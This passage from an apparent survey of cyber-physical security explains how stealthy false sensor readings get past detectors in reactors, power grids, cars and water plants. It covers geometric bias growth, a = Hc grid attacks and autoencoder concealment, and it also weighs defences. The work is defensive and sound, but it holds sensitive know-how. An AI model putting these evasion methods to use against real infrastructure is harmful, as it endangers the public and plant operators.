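A sudden "surge" attack reports the lowest valid pressure until the total is about to reach the threshold, then holds the total there. This did little damage. The reactor was only starting to respond by then, and from that point the attacker could falsify the pressure by only about 4 kPa per step. The plant returned to normal operation.

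A "bias" attack uses the constant offset in the table. A "geometric" attack starts with a tiny error and multiplies it by a fixed ratio at each step, so most of the falsification comes at the end. For example, if the error grows by about 2% per step, it can start at 4 kPa, reach 30 kPa after ten hours and end at 220 kPa without an alarm. Even if the controller responded fully to the error as it grew, the true pressure would end at about 2,920 kPa. A steeper curve would allow a larger final error but give the reactor less time to respond.

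The researchers ran each attack 20 times against the pressure sensor alone and 20 times against all three monitored sensors. The attacks evaded the detector, as intended, but the pressure stayed within the safe limit. Geometric attacks were the most successful. These results depend on the chosen thresholds, because a higher $\tau$ would allow larger errors. They also depend on the reactor's slow response. A plant that could become unsafe in ten minutes would need a much lower threshold.

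Growing an error gradually also helps an attacker evade detectors that look for its onset. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) analyses an attacker who introduces a bias a fraction $\beta$ at a time. This scales the attack's detectability at onset by $\beta^2$, so starting with a tenth of the bias makes the attack a hundred times less detectable at that point. Once the bias has fully built up, it is as detectable as one introduced all at once, so a gradual start helps little against a defender who can wait.

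### Replacing a suspect reading

When a sensor's total passes the threshold, Cárdenas and colleagues' system stops using that sensor and gives the controller the model's prediction instead. They tested this by making the pressure sensor report half the true pressure. Without the defence, the reactor reached 3,000 kPa about 13 hours into the attack, sooner than when the sensor reported its lowest valid value. The researchers do not explain this difference. With the defence, the alarm came after about 0.7 hours and the reactor stayed safe.

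They were more worried about false alarms, which make the controller ignore a working sensor. The chosen thresholds produced none in 1,000 runs of 40 hours, so they cut every threshold to a tenth of its value to produce some. The pressure sensor then gave 106 false alarms. The highest pressure was 2,794 kPa after a false alarm on any of the three sensors, and 2,757 kPa in runs without one. False alarms therefore did little harm here, whereas switching to the fixed plan at the Cologne junction multiplied the average wait by seven.

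This is partly because the reactor stays close to its linear model. While the prediction replaces the sensor reading, the controller cannot detect any disturbance that the model omits, such as an unexpected change in the feed gas. The researchers intended the replacement to last only until a person could investigate, and thought a delay of a couple of hours would be safe.

Relying on predictions for long may not work in a faster system. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, tried to identify the false sensor and keep using the others. Their method tracks which sensors contribute to each part of the estimated state. Whenever a detector raises an alarm, the method updates the probability that each sensor is under attack, then switches off the suspected sensors. On a simulated inverted pendulum, which falls over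 without constant correction, this clearly did better than relying on predictions, especially in long attacks. The method needs enough unaffected sensors to estimate the state without the suspected ones.

### Judging a detector by what it misses

An attacker who knows the detector can keep every attack below its threshold, however well the operator has tuned it. The share of attacks caught, which researchers often use to rate detectors, is then zero. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes comparing detectors by how far an undetected attacker can push the plant per unit of time. For each threshold, it plots this against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less damage for the same frequency of false alarms.

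They measure the time between false alarms because a low percentage can still mean frequent false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that makes a decision every second raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

Their assessment of a detector in a room-sized water treatment plant depended on the measure they used. The detector, which combined a simple linear model of the water's acidity with a CUSUM test, caught every attack in their initial trials. But an attacker who adapted to the detection threshold got past a more elaborate linear model and could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes, making the water acidic enough to damage the plant's filters. With the best nonlinear model they tried, this took more than five minutes.

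In the same plant, the researchers falsified the water-level readings from a tank to make it overflow. The single-step test could prevent a spill only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. The CUSUM test prevented a spill while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes. CUSUM also did better on data from a working water utility and, except at extremely low thresholds, in a simulated power grid. Most of the earlier studies the researchers reviewed had used single-step tests.

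Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, explain the difference mathematically. Their tests use the squared residual, scaled by its normal variation. A single-step test raises an alarm when this value exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, so an attacker can hold it just below $\alpha$ forever. Under CUSUM, the attacker can use up the threshold $\tau$ once, but must then keep the value at or below the allowance $b$. For a stable plant, the ratio between the long-run limits on the errors an attacker can cause is

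$$\frac{\text{limit under the single-step test}}{\text{limit under CUSUM}} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{b}}$$

In a simulated reactor with three sensors, tuning both tests to a false-alarm rate of 2% gave $\alpha = 9.83$ and $b = 6$. The limit was 1.28 times as high under the single-step test as under CUSUM. For a system with two sensors and a false-alarm rate between 1% and 10%, the paper puts the ratio at two or more, but its formula gives about 1.5 to 2.1. CUSUM's long-run advantage is therefore moderate in these examples.

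The threshold $\tau$ does not appear in the formula. Raising it reduces false alarms and lets the attacker do more harm at the start, but the effect of that early harm fades. In the long run the allowance $b$ matters more, and it cannot go below the average value in normal operation. CUSUM also has the advantage that an attacker who wants to use the whole threshold must know the current total, which depends on every reading since the test last reset.

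No setting removes the trade-off. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) studied a single-step test with a threshold just high enough that normal disturbances never trigger it. The paper compared the guaranteed limits on the error in the controller's estimate of the true state, with and without a hidden attack. The limit under attack was always at least as high as the normal one, and the two would rarely be equal in practice. A safety margin based on normal errors may therefore be too small. The designer can widen the margin, accept some false alarms, or make the estimate depend less on the sensors, which also makes it slower to correct ordinary errors. If the plant is unstable without its controller, a hidden attack can make the error grow without limit.

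The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes the same trade-off between undetected damage and false alarms. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) uses the worst undetected damage to judge the plant model as well. It defines an "attack margin", the fraction by which a physical conservation law reduces the worst hidden error in estimates of crowd movement. Each extra compromised sensor gives the attacker another way to falsify the data undetected, but the law can rule out only a limited number of these ways.

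### False readings that grow forever

A detector that monitors only the controller's output can miss much larger errors than the CUSUM test does. *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback* (Hassan and Sandberg, 2025) studies control loops that contain integrators, which are components that add up their input over time. A heating controller with integral action contains one integrator. A moving object behaves like two in a row, because force adds up to speed and speed adds up to distance.

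Hassan and Sandberg's detector compares the controller's output, before it reaches the integrators, with its normal course. The attacker adds an error to the measurement that grows in proportion to $t^a$, where $t$ is time. For a certain class of loops with $q$ integrators, they proved that if $a \le q$, the attacker can keep the change in the controller's output below any chosen limit by scaling the error down enough. If $a < q$, the change also shrinks toward zero over time. So with two integrators, the error can grow at a constant rate forever while its effect on the signal the detector monitors shrinks toward zero.

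In a simulation of a loop outside that class, the true output grew without limit while the measurement the controller received settled back to its normal value. A range check would also have accepted that measurement. The same effect occurred in a milder form in the room that warmed while its logged temperature stayed at 22 °C.

The result applies to this monitored signal, but a defender can choose another. In the simulated loop, summing the controller's output twice would recover the true output, though noise would make the sum unreliable over a long period. Cárdenas and colleagues' test should also catch the attack while the test's model stays accurate, because the predicted measurement would rise with the control signals and the reported one would not. Even a good residual test can miss the covert and replay attacks described earlier.

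### Without a reliable model

Some learned controllers, such as the Cologne policy, have no plant model, so the defender has to build one. The allowance $b$ must exceed that model's average error. If the pressure model were wrong by 30 kPa on average instead of about 4, an attacker could keep a 30 kPa bias forever, and the 20-hour limit would rise from 54 to at least 80 kPa. The threshold would probably have to rise as well to avoid false alarms.

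In Urbina and colleagues' simulated power grid, about ten times as much deviation could go undetected when the model predicted the grid's frequency only from its own past as when it also used the control commands. This is encouraging for learned controllers, because their operators can usually record both the reported measurements and the actions and fit a predictive model to them, without needing to build one from the laws of physics. At the water utility, using one signal to help predict another that it closely tracked also reduced the damage an attacker could do, provided the attacker had compromised only one of the two.

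Good records may be harder to get than the reactor study suggests. Its 10,000 attack-free runs total 400,000 hours of operation, or about 46 years. A real plant could estimate the average residual from much less data, but it would need long records to estimate the rate of rare false alarms. The records must also be free of falsification, and a model fitted to normal conditions may be inaccurate in the unusual conditions an attack causes.

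Learning the predictions from data does not guarantee safety either. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) also used the Tennessee Eastman process, with detectors that use regression to predict one measurement from others. An attacker who could see every measurement and control signal, and who tailored the false readings to the detector, drove the reactor's pressure to an unsafe level.

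Even with a good model, the test limits the size of the false reading, not the harm it causes. With the reactor's controllers, a 54 kPa bias causes a pressure error of roughly the same size. A neural network near a switching boundary may respond out of proportion to the bias, so its operator would have to test the controller with biases up to the limit.

At the Cologne junction, a residual test might still help, because the damaging reports were large and persistent. If a traffic model predicted queues to within two cars on average, a CUSUM test would eventually limit the invented queue to little more than two cars, well below the 10 or 20 that Saleh and colleagues simulated. But traffic can back up within minutes, so the test would need a low threshold to detect false reports quickly, and that would cause more false alarms.

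## Power grids: false readings that agree with one another

The CUSUM test on the reactor compared each sensor with a prediction based on the control signals. A power grid's operator can check the meters against one another at any moment, because there are many more meters than unknown quantities.

### How a control centre estimates the grid's state

A bus is a junction where lines, generators and customers connect. Meters record how much power enters or leaves the grid at each bus and how much flows along each line. From these readings the control centre works out the voltage angle at each bus, which describes the timing of its alternating voltage relative to a reference bus. In a simplified model that engineers often use, called the DC model, the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. Every reading is then a weighted sum of angles plus some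 error:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $x$ holds the $n$ unknown angles, $z$ the $m$ readings and $e$ the meter errors. The matrix $H$ depends on which lines are connected and on their electrical properties.

Because $m$ is larger than $n$ and every meter has some error, no set of angles fits all the readings exactly. The control centre calculates the best fit, giving more weight to more accurate meters:

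$$\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z$$

The matrix $W$ holds one weight per meter, equal to one divided by the variance of that meter's error. The residual is now a list of differences, $z - H\hat{x}$, and the test raises an alarm when the residual's overall size $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the operator can calculate the $\tau$ that gives a chosen false-alarm rate. After an alarm, a common procedure is to remove the meter whose residual is largest relative to its normal variation and refit, repeating both steps until the test passes.

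### Three meters and one wrong answer

Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity and all read 10. Then $H$ is a column of three ones, and the best fit is the average.

| Meters raised by 3 | Reports | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| One | 10, 10, 13 | 11 | −1, −1, 2 |
| Two | 10, 13, 13 | 12 | −2, 1, 1 |
| Three | 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 |

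If one meter is false, it has the largest residual, and removing it brings the estimate back to 10. If two are false, the accurate one has the largest residual, so the usual procedure removes it and the estimate becomes 13. If all three are false, every residual is zero, so there is no alarm.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen in a whole grid. If the attacker adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, for any list of angle errors $c$, the new estimate is

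$$\hat{x}_a = \hat{x} + (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W H c = \hat{x} + c$$

and the new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The estimate moves by exactly $c$ and the residual does not change, because $Hc$ is the change the meters would show if the true angles had moved by $c$.

Lowering the threshold does not help, because the false readings produce the same residual as the true readings would have. The test detects disagreement between meters, so it misses false readings that are consistent with one another. Engineers already had methods for finding multiple bad readings that mask one another, but Liu and colleagues point out that those methods all relied on the same residual test to decide whether anything was wrong.

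### How many meters, and how much knowledge

Liu and colleagues simulated five standard test grids, the largest with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. In each grid, an attacker who could choose which meters to falsify needed only four to introduce some undetected error into the estimate.

The number of meters is so small because most buses connect to only a few others. If a bus is connected by a single line, changing its angle affects the power entering at that bus and at its neighbour, and the flow readings at the two ends of the line. Changing one chosen angle without affecting the others required ten meters or fewer for most angles, and fewer than 40 for any angle in the 300-bus grid.

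An attacker who cannot choose the meters needs far more of them. An attacker with a random 30% of the meters could mount a hidden attack in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid but only 10% on a 118-bus grid. A hidden attack always exists once the attacker controls more than $m - n$ meters, about 73% of the meters in the 300-bus grid. In the three-meter example, $m - n$ is 2, so the attacker needs all three.

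When the researchers counted the meters needed to change particular angles, they used false angles 100 times the real ones. A range check would probably reject many of the resulting readings. But the algebra works for a $c$ of any size, so an attacker could use the same meters and scale the error down until every reading looked ordinary, though this would also reduce the harm.

The attacker must also know $H$. In the journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) stress that this is hard, because a grid's layout changes often with maintenance and equipment failures, and the current layout is normally available only in control centres. Many meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The DC model is also less accurate on large grids, which may limit the attack there. Liu, Ning and Reiter had warned of catastrophic impacts in the 2009 version.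 In the later one, they leave the practical consequences to further research and add a way to do more harm by using the small errors that the residual test normally tolerates.

### Attackers without a model of the grid

More recent attacks need much less knowledge. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with no map of the grid and no information about the estimator or its detectors. This attacker has only the past and present readings of the compromised sensors, and learns from them roughly how power and voltage vary together. A generative model then produces false readings that stay within the historical range and look like normal operation.

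The researchers used the 300-bus grid with a year of real hourly demand from PJM, a US grid operator, and let the attacker control between 10% and 100% of the sensors. The estimator used the full nonlinear equations instead of the DC model. On average, both the standard residual tests and ten learned detectors missed the attack more than 80% of the time. The learned detectors' training had included examples of the attack, but the best of them still missed it about three-quarters of the time.

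Checking readings against the equations of power flow helped against cruder attacks. One neural-network detector missed 90% of random changes to the readings, while a version with these checks missed only 5%.

The attack badly distorted the control centre's estimate of where customers were using power. Counting overestimates and underestimates alike, the errors across all buses added up to an average of 22% of total demand, or about 4.1 GW. The estimate of total demand was wrong by only about 30 MW on average, because overestimates at some buses cancelled underestimates at others, so an operator who checked only the total would notice very little.

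The study placed sensors at 87 of the 300 buses, chosen to cover the grid with as few sensors as possible. This saves money, but it probably also helps the attacker, because fewer correct readings are left to contradict a false one. The study used a single test grid and did not simulate how the operator would respond to the wrong estimate.

#### One false signal in a car

An attack on a car may need to falsify only one signal. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates a lane-keeping system with a conventional controller. The system uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's state a moment ahead and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The attacker records normal traffic on the car's internal network, learns how the signals usually behave, and falsifies only the car's reported position in the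 lane.

The car went more than a metre off course and spent most of the attack outside its lane. Five learned detectors and a residual test, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate, raised alarms on at most 2.4% of the samples. An attacker with the full design data did about as well. The simulated car was light and travelled at 20 km/h, and the attack depends on driving conditions similar to those in the recording.

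The $a = Hc$ result helps to explain why a single signal was enough. The car's other two signals, its heading and turning rate, would be the same anywhere in the lane, so only one reading has to change for all three to match those of a car half a metre to the left.

A Kalman filter adds a condition, because it also checks each reading against its own prediction. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) explain that in a linear system a perfectly hidden error must develop over time just as a real displacement would:

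$$c_{k+1} = A c_k$$

where $A$ describes how the state changes from one time step to the next. A constant sideways error meets this condition, because a car that is half a metre to the left and pointing straight ahead stays half a metre to the left. A constant temperature error does not, because a room that is 3 °C too warm cools down unless the heater works harder. That is why the false thermometer in the room example left a lasting residual. A defender can use this condition to look for the quantities that most need a second, independent sensor, which are those that stay where they are put.

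Ud din and colleagues' attack was also learned from normal recordings alone. It pushed a simulated car out of its lane and, in a real-time test with truck hardware, changed the speed by about 8 km/h without crossing the detection threshold.

#### What this does to a risk rating

Carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, to decide which attacks to guard against first. One of its methods scores the effort an attack requires on five factors. A lower total means that the attack is more feasible, and the feasibility and the severity of the harm together give a risk value from 1 to 5. ud din and Ahmed scored the lane-keeping attack for two kinds of attacker:

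| Factor | Attacker with design data | Attacker with recordings only |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 7 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 8 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |
| Risk value | 3 | 5 |

These scores are the researchers' judgement, but their direction is hard to dispute. A manufacturer that gave stealthy attacks a low priority because they require confidential design data would need to revise that priority.

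The standard also gives a 5 to much cruder attacks, such as sending random values, which the detectors flagged almost every time. ud din and Ahmed therefore propose a formula of their own that takes detection into account:

$$R = 1 + I \cdot F \cdot E$$

where $I$ is the impact, $F$ the feasibility, and $E$ the share of attacked samples that the best detector misses. The stealthy attack scores 4.91 and the random values 1.01. A replay attack scores 1.83, because the best detector flagged only 79% of its samples. That seems too high, since a detector that raises an alarm on four samples out of five would expose the attack almost at once. The formula also depends on which detectors the manufacturer happens to test, and a new attack could change $E$ overnight.

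### From a false estimate to a control decision

The lane-keeping controller steers until the car's estimated position is correct, so an error in the estimate puts the car in the wrong place. In a power grid, the estimate can affect the generators through automatic generation control, a conventional control loop that adjusts their output to keep the frequency steady. *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who tries to disturb this loop. Sensors called phasor measurement units send time-stamped readings to a data concentrator, which passes them to the control centre. The control centre estimates the grid's state, runs the residual test and sends new settings to the generators.

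If the reported frequency is 0.05 Hz too low, a loop with integral action and a 60 Hz target settles at a true frequency of 60.05 Hz, just as the heated room settled above its setpoint. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere in a connected grid, so a single false reading would stand out, and the attacker would have to falsify the others to match. In the threat model that Haider and colleagues use, limits on how fast readings may change also force the attacker to introduce the error gradually.

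In a smaller, hypothetical example, a conventional controller stops charging a 100 ampere-hour battery at 90%. The controller cannot measure the stored charge directly, so it estimates it by adding up the current flowing in and subtracting the current flowing out. If the sensor understates the charging current by 1 A, the estimate is 10 ampere-hours too low after ten hours of charging. The controller then stops when the battery is full. A learned charging policy that relied on this estimate would make the same mistake.

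A battery's voltage also rises as it fills. A controller that estimated the charge from both current and voltage could detect the error, unless the attacker lowered the voltage readings to match. An independent cut-off with its own voltage sensor would still work.

### Protecting enough meters

One defence is to protect some of the meters so that an attacker cannot alter them. A hidden attack must then leave every protected reading unchanged. If the protected meters alone are enough to determine all $n$ angles, only $c = 0$ leaves their readings unchanged, so no perfectly hidden attack exists. This takes at least $n$ well-placed meters, or about 300 of the 1,122 in the largest test grid. Liu and colleagues cite 2010 work by Bobba and others that established a lower bound on the number of meters to protect.

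In the three-meter example, protecting one meter is enough to make the attack detectable. The attacker can raise only the other two readings, which leaves residuals of −2, 1 and 1. These set off the alarm if the threshold is low enough, but the residual largest in size belongs to the protected meter. An operator who followed the usual removal procedure would discard the only trustworthy reading, so the procedure has to exempt protected meters.

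Securing more than a quarter of a grid's meters is a large job, because both the meters and their communications need protection. A line outage changes $H$, and the protected meters may then no longer be enough to determine every angle, so an operator would want to protect some spare meters. The attacker can still use the small errors that the test tolerates.

Protecting fewer meters may still be worthwhile. At a bus on the end of a single line, securing any one of the four relevant meters blocks the four-meter attack. The attacker would then have to change other angles too, which means falsifying more readings.

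### Changing the labels on the sensors

An attack of the form $a = Hc$ works only if each false value reaches the right place in the calculation. A moving-target defence keeps changing the system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Some versions alter the electrical properties of the lines, which changes $H$. ROAM instead shuffles the sensors' identification labels between the data concentrator and the control centre. An attacker who tries to alter one sensor's reading may then alter another's, so the false readings no longer fit together and the residual test can detect them.

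The control centre has to undo the shuffle. It can do this in about 1.5 milliseconds with a secret number, called a seed, that it shares with the concentrator. It can also match the incoming values to a learned model's predictions of each sensor's reading. This needs no seed but takes about 90 milliseconds. Using the seed for 60% of the shuffled sensors and prediction for the other 40% takes 16 to 18 milliseconds.

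Haider and colleagues compared these methods on a 14-bus grid. The last three columns show the share of false readings that both reached their target and escaped detection:

| Sensors relabelled | False readings reaching their target | Undetected, seed secret | Undetected, seed stolen | Undetected, mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 12.7% | 46.2% | 11.6% |
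| 40% | 34.8% | 5.4% | 29.0% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 19.4% | 3.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| 80% | 10.2% | 2.3% | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 6.0% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 1.3% |

If an attacker steals the seed, light shuffling is worse than no shuffling. The researchers explain that the control centre then undoes the shuffle wrongly and can put false readings back where the attacker wanted them. The mixed method should limit this damage to the sensors that use the seed, but the researchers have not yet measured its performance with a stolen seed.

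Even before any shuffling, only 30.6% of the false readings escaped the detector, which is also surprisingly low, since a perfect $a = Hc$ attack would escape the residual test every time. The test attacks were therefore easier to detect than the ones Liu and colleagues described, and the table does not show how well the defence would work against those.

An RL agent runs the defence in ROAM, choosing at each decision how many sensors to relabel, which ones, and how many of them should use the seed. On attacks held back from training, the agent kept the undetected share below 3% in grids of 14, 57 and 118 buses. The researchers then ran the trained agent in a real-time simulator of the 118-bus grid with 18 virtual sensors and one physical one. The detection rate reached 83.2% by the end of the session, compared with about 93% in the earlier simulations, and the defence neutralised 290 of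 342 attacked data frames. Label changes took an average of 78 milliseconds to take effect, and at most 383, in a three-second cycle.

The defence assumes that the attacker cannot reach the channel carrying the seed or tamper with the sensors. It also assumes that the attacker cannot work out the new labels within one data frame, which lasts 17 to 33 milliseconds. Doing so by matching values to predictions currently takes longer than that for a large set of sensors, but faster computers could do it in time. Because the concentrator does the shuffling, a reading falsified before it gets there would apparently be relabelled and then restored to its proper place like any other. Relabelling would then give no protection against an attacker who controls the sensors, such as the one Islam and colleagues simulated.

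ROAM's agent is itself a learned controller, and it bases its decisions on the estimates that the attacker is trying to corrupt. Haider and colleagues tested it against an RL-trained attacker that could observe how many sensors the agent had relabelled and how many used the seed. The undetected share stayed below 2.6%, but the average error in the targeted readings rose from 15% to 38% on the 14-bus grid and from 32% to 58% on the 57-bus grid. A control centre would then know about most of the false readings but still lack good values to replace them.

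## Water systems: what learned anomaly detectors miss

A power grid's control centre checks meter readings against equations that engineers have already written. Writing equations for all of a water plant's tanks, pumps, filters and chemical dosing would take a lot of work, so many researchers instead train a detector on records of normal operation.

Much of this research uses three data sets. SWaT comes from the room-sized treatment plant in Singapore where Urbina and colleagues tested their detectors. WADI comes from another Singapore testbed, which pumps water through reservoirs to six consumer tanks. BATADAL was made for a detection competition and contains simulated data from a town's supply network, covering a year of normal operation and 14 attacks.

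### From written rules to learned behaviour

SWaT also has a set of 23 hand-written rules. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule for the first tank as an example. If the tank's level is at or below 500 mm, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later. A level of 480 mm and a closed valve would each pass a range check, but the rule rejects the two together if they persist.

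Someone has to think of each rule, and some attacks break none of them. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), nine physical rules identified 20 of the 35 recorded attacks on SWaT.

A reconstruction detector learns such relationships from data. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied one built around an autoencoder, a neural network trained to output a copy of its input. Because it trains only on normal readings, it copies familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector measures how bad the copy is:

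$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \hat{r}_i\right)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the reading from sensor $i$, $\hat{r}_i$ is the network's copy of it and $n$ is the number of sensors. The alarm threshold is the error that only 0.5% of the training readings exceed. To reduce false alarms, the detector averages $\varepsilon$ over the last 60 seconds for WADI and 45 minutes for BATADAL. With these settings, it flagged 68% of the readings taken during attacks on WADI and 60% on BATADAL, along with about 1% of normal readings.

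A detector that averages its error over all sensors can miss a single false reading. Suppose a plant has 82 sensors, all scaled from 0 to 1, and the detector raises an alarm when the mean squared error exceeds 0.001. If the network reproduces the other 81 readings perfectly, its error on the last one can reach $\sqrt{82 \times 0.001} \approx 0.29$, or 29% of that sensor's range, without triggering an alarm. The real margin is probably smaller, because a false reading also tends to make the network reproduce related sensors' readings less accurately.

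### Hiding an attack with four sensors

The attacker in this study is already disturbing the plant, for example by sending false commands to pumps, and falsifies the readings on their way to the detector. These readings only hide the harm, whereas those at the Cologne junction caused it. If the plant's controller also received the false readings, they could cause harm as well as hide it.

Erba and colleagues compared three ways to conceal an attack. The simplest is to replay readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day. An attacker who knows the detector completely can find the reading with the largest error, replace it with a better-fitting value from that sensor's normal range, which would pass a range check, and repeat until the total error is below the detector's threshold. An attacker who knows only that the detector uses deep learning can train a separate autoencoder on intercepted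 normal data and use it to make abnormal readings look normal.

The table shows the share of readings during attacks that the detector still flagged:

| Sensors falsified | Old readings replayed | Attacker knows the detector | Attacker has only normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADI: none | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| WADI: 4 of 82 | 44% | 12% | 27% |
| WADI: 10 of 82 | 65% | 8% | 32% |
| WADI: 30 of 82 | 89% | 7% | 45% |
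| WADI: all 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| BATADAL: none | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| BATADAL: 4 of 43 | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| BATADAL: 10 of 43 | 78% | 22% | 35% |
| BATADAL: 25 of 43 | 94% | 16% | 37% |
| BATADAL: all 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |

These figures assume that the attacker can pick the most useful sensors for each attack. A more realistic attacker takes over one of the small computers that run part of the plant and controls only the sensors connected to it. This attacker still cut detection on WADI to 12% with full knowledge of the detector and 36% without it. On BATADAL, detection fell to 34% with or without that knowledge. An attacker who could not read the other sensors did somewhat worse, leaving detection at 45% and 39%.

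The method that needs no knowledge of the detector also worked on two other types of neural network. When the attacker controlled every sensor, detection on BATADAL fell from 63% to 12% for one and from 67% to 18% for the other. Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and repeated five of the recorded attacks, again with the attacker controlling every sensor. The detector caught four of the attacks when they were not concealed, but none when they were. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites a similar result by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid attacks on SWaT by compromising an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors.

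### Why copying some of the sensors can backfire

On BATADAL, the detection rate was 60% when the attacker left the sensor readings alone and 94% when the attacker replayed readings from 25 of the 43 sensors.

Suppose a pump is filling a tank, but at this time yesterday the pump was off and the level was falling. If the attacker replays yesterday's level but not the flow reading, the detector receives a strong inflow and a falling level. Both readings are within range, and the inflow is real, but the network has rarely seen them together and reconstructs them poorly. Replaying the flow reading as well removes that contradiction but may create another with the pressure in the pipe. The contradictions disappear only when the attacker replays nearly every reading.

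Erba and colleagues found that an attacker must replay about 95% of the sensors to stay hidden. This fits the BATADAL dataset better than WADI, where replaying four well-chosen sensors cut detection from 68% to 44%, and replaying 70 of the 82 cut it to 55%. A defender therefore can't rely on detecting a partial replay.

The other two methods avoid most of these contradictions because they calculate each false value from the current readings. The power grid attacker did this with the matrix $H$, while the attacker here uses a learned model or the detector itself.

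### Impossible signals that pass

A detector might catch the attacks in a data set without having learned how the plant works. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested for this by sending detectors signals that no working plant would produce. One signal kept every sensor at its average value, and another was random noise with each sensor's usual average and spread. A human operator could easily spot either on a chart.

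They tested four detectors, none of which used deep learning:

| Detector | Data | Normal readings wrongly flagged | Attack readings flagged, no concealment | Constant signal | Random noise | Full replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD (Aoudi and colleagues) | One tank level, SWaT | 9% | 63% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Automatically extracted rules (Cheng Feng and colleagues) | 43 signals, BATADAL | 2% | 47% | 0.05% | 49% | 1% |
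| Prediction from past values, with CUSUM (Urbina and colleagues) | One pressure sensor, BATADAL | 1% | 28% | 0% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Support vector machine (Yuqi Chen and colleagues) | Three sensors, simulated SWaT | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

PASAD compares the recent run of readings from one sensor with the average of many normal runs. A flat line at the sensor's usual value and noise around that value are both close to that average. Erba and Tippenhauer concluded that PASAD had learned how the values are distributed but not how the process moves from one value to the next.

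The extracted rules failed for a different reason. They specify what must follow a given event, so none applies when the plant appears frozen and nothing happens. Holding four of the 43 signals constant cut detection to about 1%. Plain noise failed as an attack because it produced random pump and valve states that broke the rules. When the researchers instead held the pump and valve states constant, or reported ones the rules did not cover, detection fell to 5%.

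The third detector predicts each pressure reading from the previous 20. A constant signal is easy to predict, so the residual stays near zero and the CUSUM total never grows. Noise with the usual spread set off the alarm, but noise with half that spread almost always went undetected. The detector uses the simplest of the models that Urbina and colleagues studied, and the same type did poorly in their simulated power grid.

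Only Chen and colleagues' detector held up. It checks readings from three sensors together and compares them with the same sensors' readings 100 time steps later. Replaying one of the three sensors left detection at 96%, and replaying two left it at 77%. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it without the later readings, a constant signal at each sensor's median cut detection to zero. When they retrained it on a single sensor, it missed every false signal they tried. Checking several sensors together and over time seems to have protected it.

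It also had the easiest test, with three simulated sensors and no attacker who tailored false readings to it. The other detectors' scores are also approximate, because Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from published descriptions, could not reproduce Feng and colleagues' original results on SWaT or WADI, and read PASAD's threshold off a graph.

### Setting thresholds for an attacker who adapts

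Jia and colleagues tested whether a learned detector is harder to fool when it is combined with written rules. Their attacker knew everything about a neural-network detector for SWaT, but could only check whether a set of readings passed the rules. Changing the sensor readings by 1% cut the detector's accuracy from 89% to 52%. Larger changes, which also falsified the reported states of pumps and valves, cut it to 29%, but the rules caught 88% of these altered readings. The attacker then searched for pump and valve states that would pass the rules. The resulting readings did pass, and the detector's accuracy was still only 40%.

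Training a second detector on examples of the attack did not solve the problem. On SWaT, models trained on 10% changes to sensor readings did no better than chance at detecting 1% changes.

*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* takes the attacker's response into account when choosing the thresholds. The study used the simulated chemical reactor rather than a water plant, but the method would suit any plant that predicts each sensor from the others. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds to it. The defender sets a threshold for each sensor, and the attacker finds the largest false reading that stays hidden:

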